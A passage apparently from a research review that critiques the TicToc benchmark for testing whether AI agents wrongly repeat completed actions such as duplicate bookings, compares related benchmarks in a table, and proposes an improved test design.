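TicToc can't show whether an assistant would pay Sara twice, for three reasons. It presents the repeated request as if the user had forgotten the first one, so it has no matching case where the same history shows that the user wants a second booking. It counts any tool call the same way, whether the assistant looks up the existing booking or makes another. It also doesn't give the assistant the option to ask the user. TicToc dropped 2,576 of 5,592 examples (46%) because the annotators' average answer fell between a clear yes and a clear no. Some of those are probably cases where an assistant should ask.

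The purchasing project that Zhang, Kweon and Han used to test task records also has a user who repeats requests for finished steps, but its instructions tell the agent in advance what a repeat means.

Other tests cover one part of the problem:

| Test | Does the user repeat a request? | Can asking the user be right? | Does it count duplicates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TicToc | Yes | No | No |
| AgentAbstain | No | Yes | No |
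| UndoBench | No | No | Yes |
| LIMBO | No | No, but agents can ask an operator | Yes |

Mazza and Levi label whether a customer has raised the same problem three times, but not whether the chatbot should repeat an action. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) scores whether an agent detects that it has been repeating its own actions. In one task in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a customer wants "the exact same flight" as a recent one but gives a new date, so there is little doubt that the request is new.

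A developer could build the missing test by extending TicToc. Each conversation with a repeated booking would need a matching one in which the user has good reason to want two bookings. The test would also need a simulated user who can answer questions and a working booking system that records every reservation. The examples the researchers dropped would be a good place to look for unclear cases.
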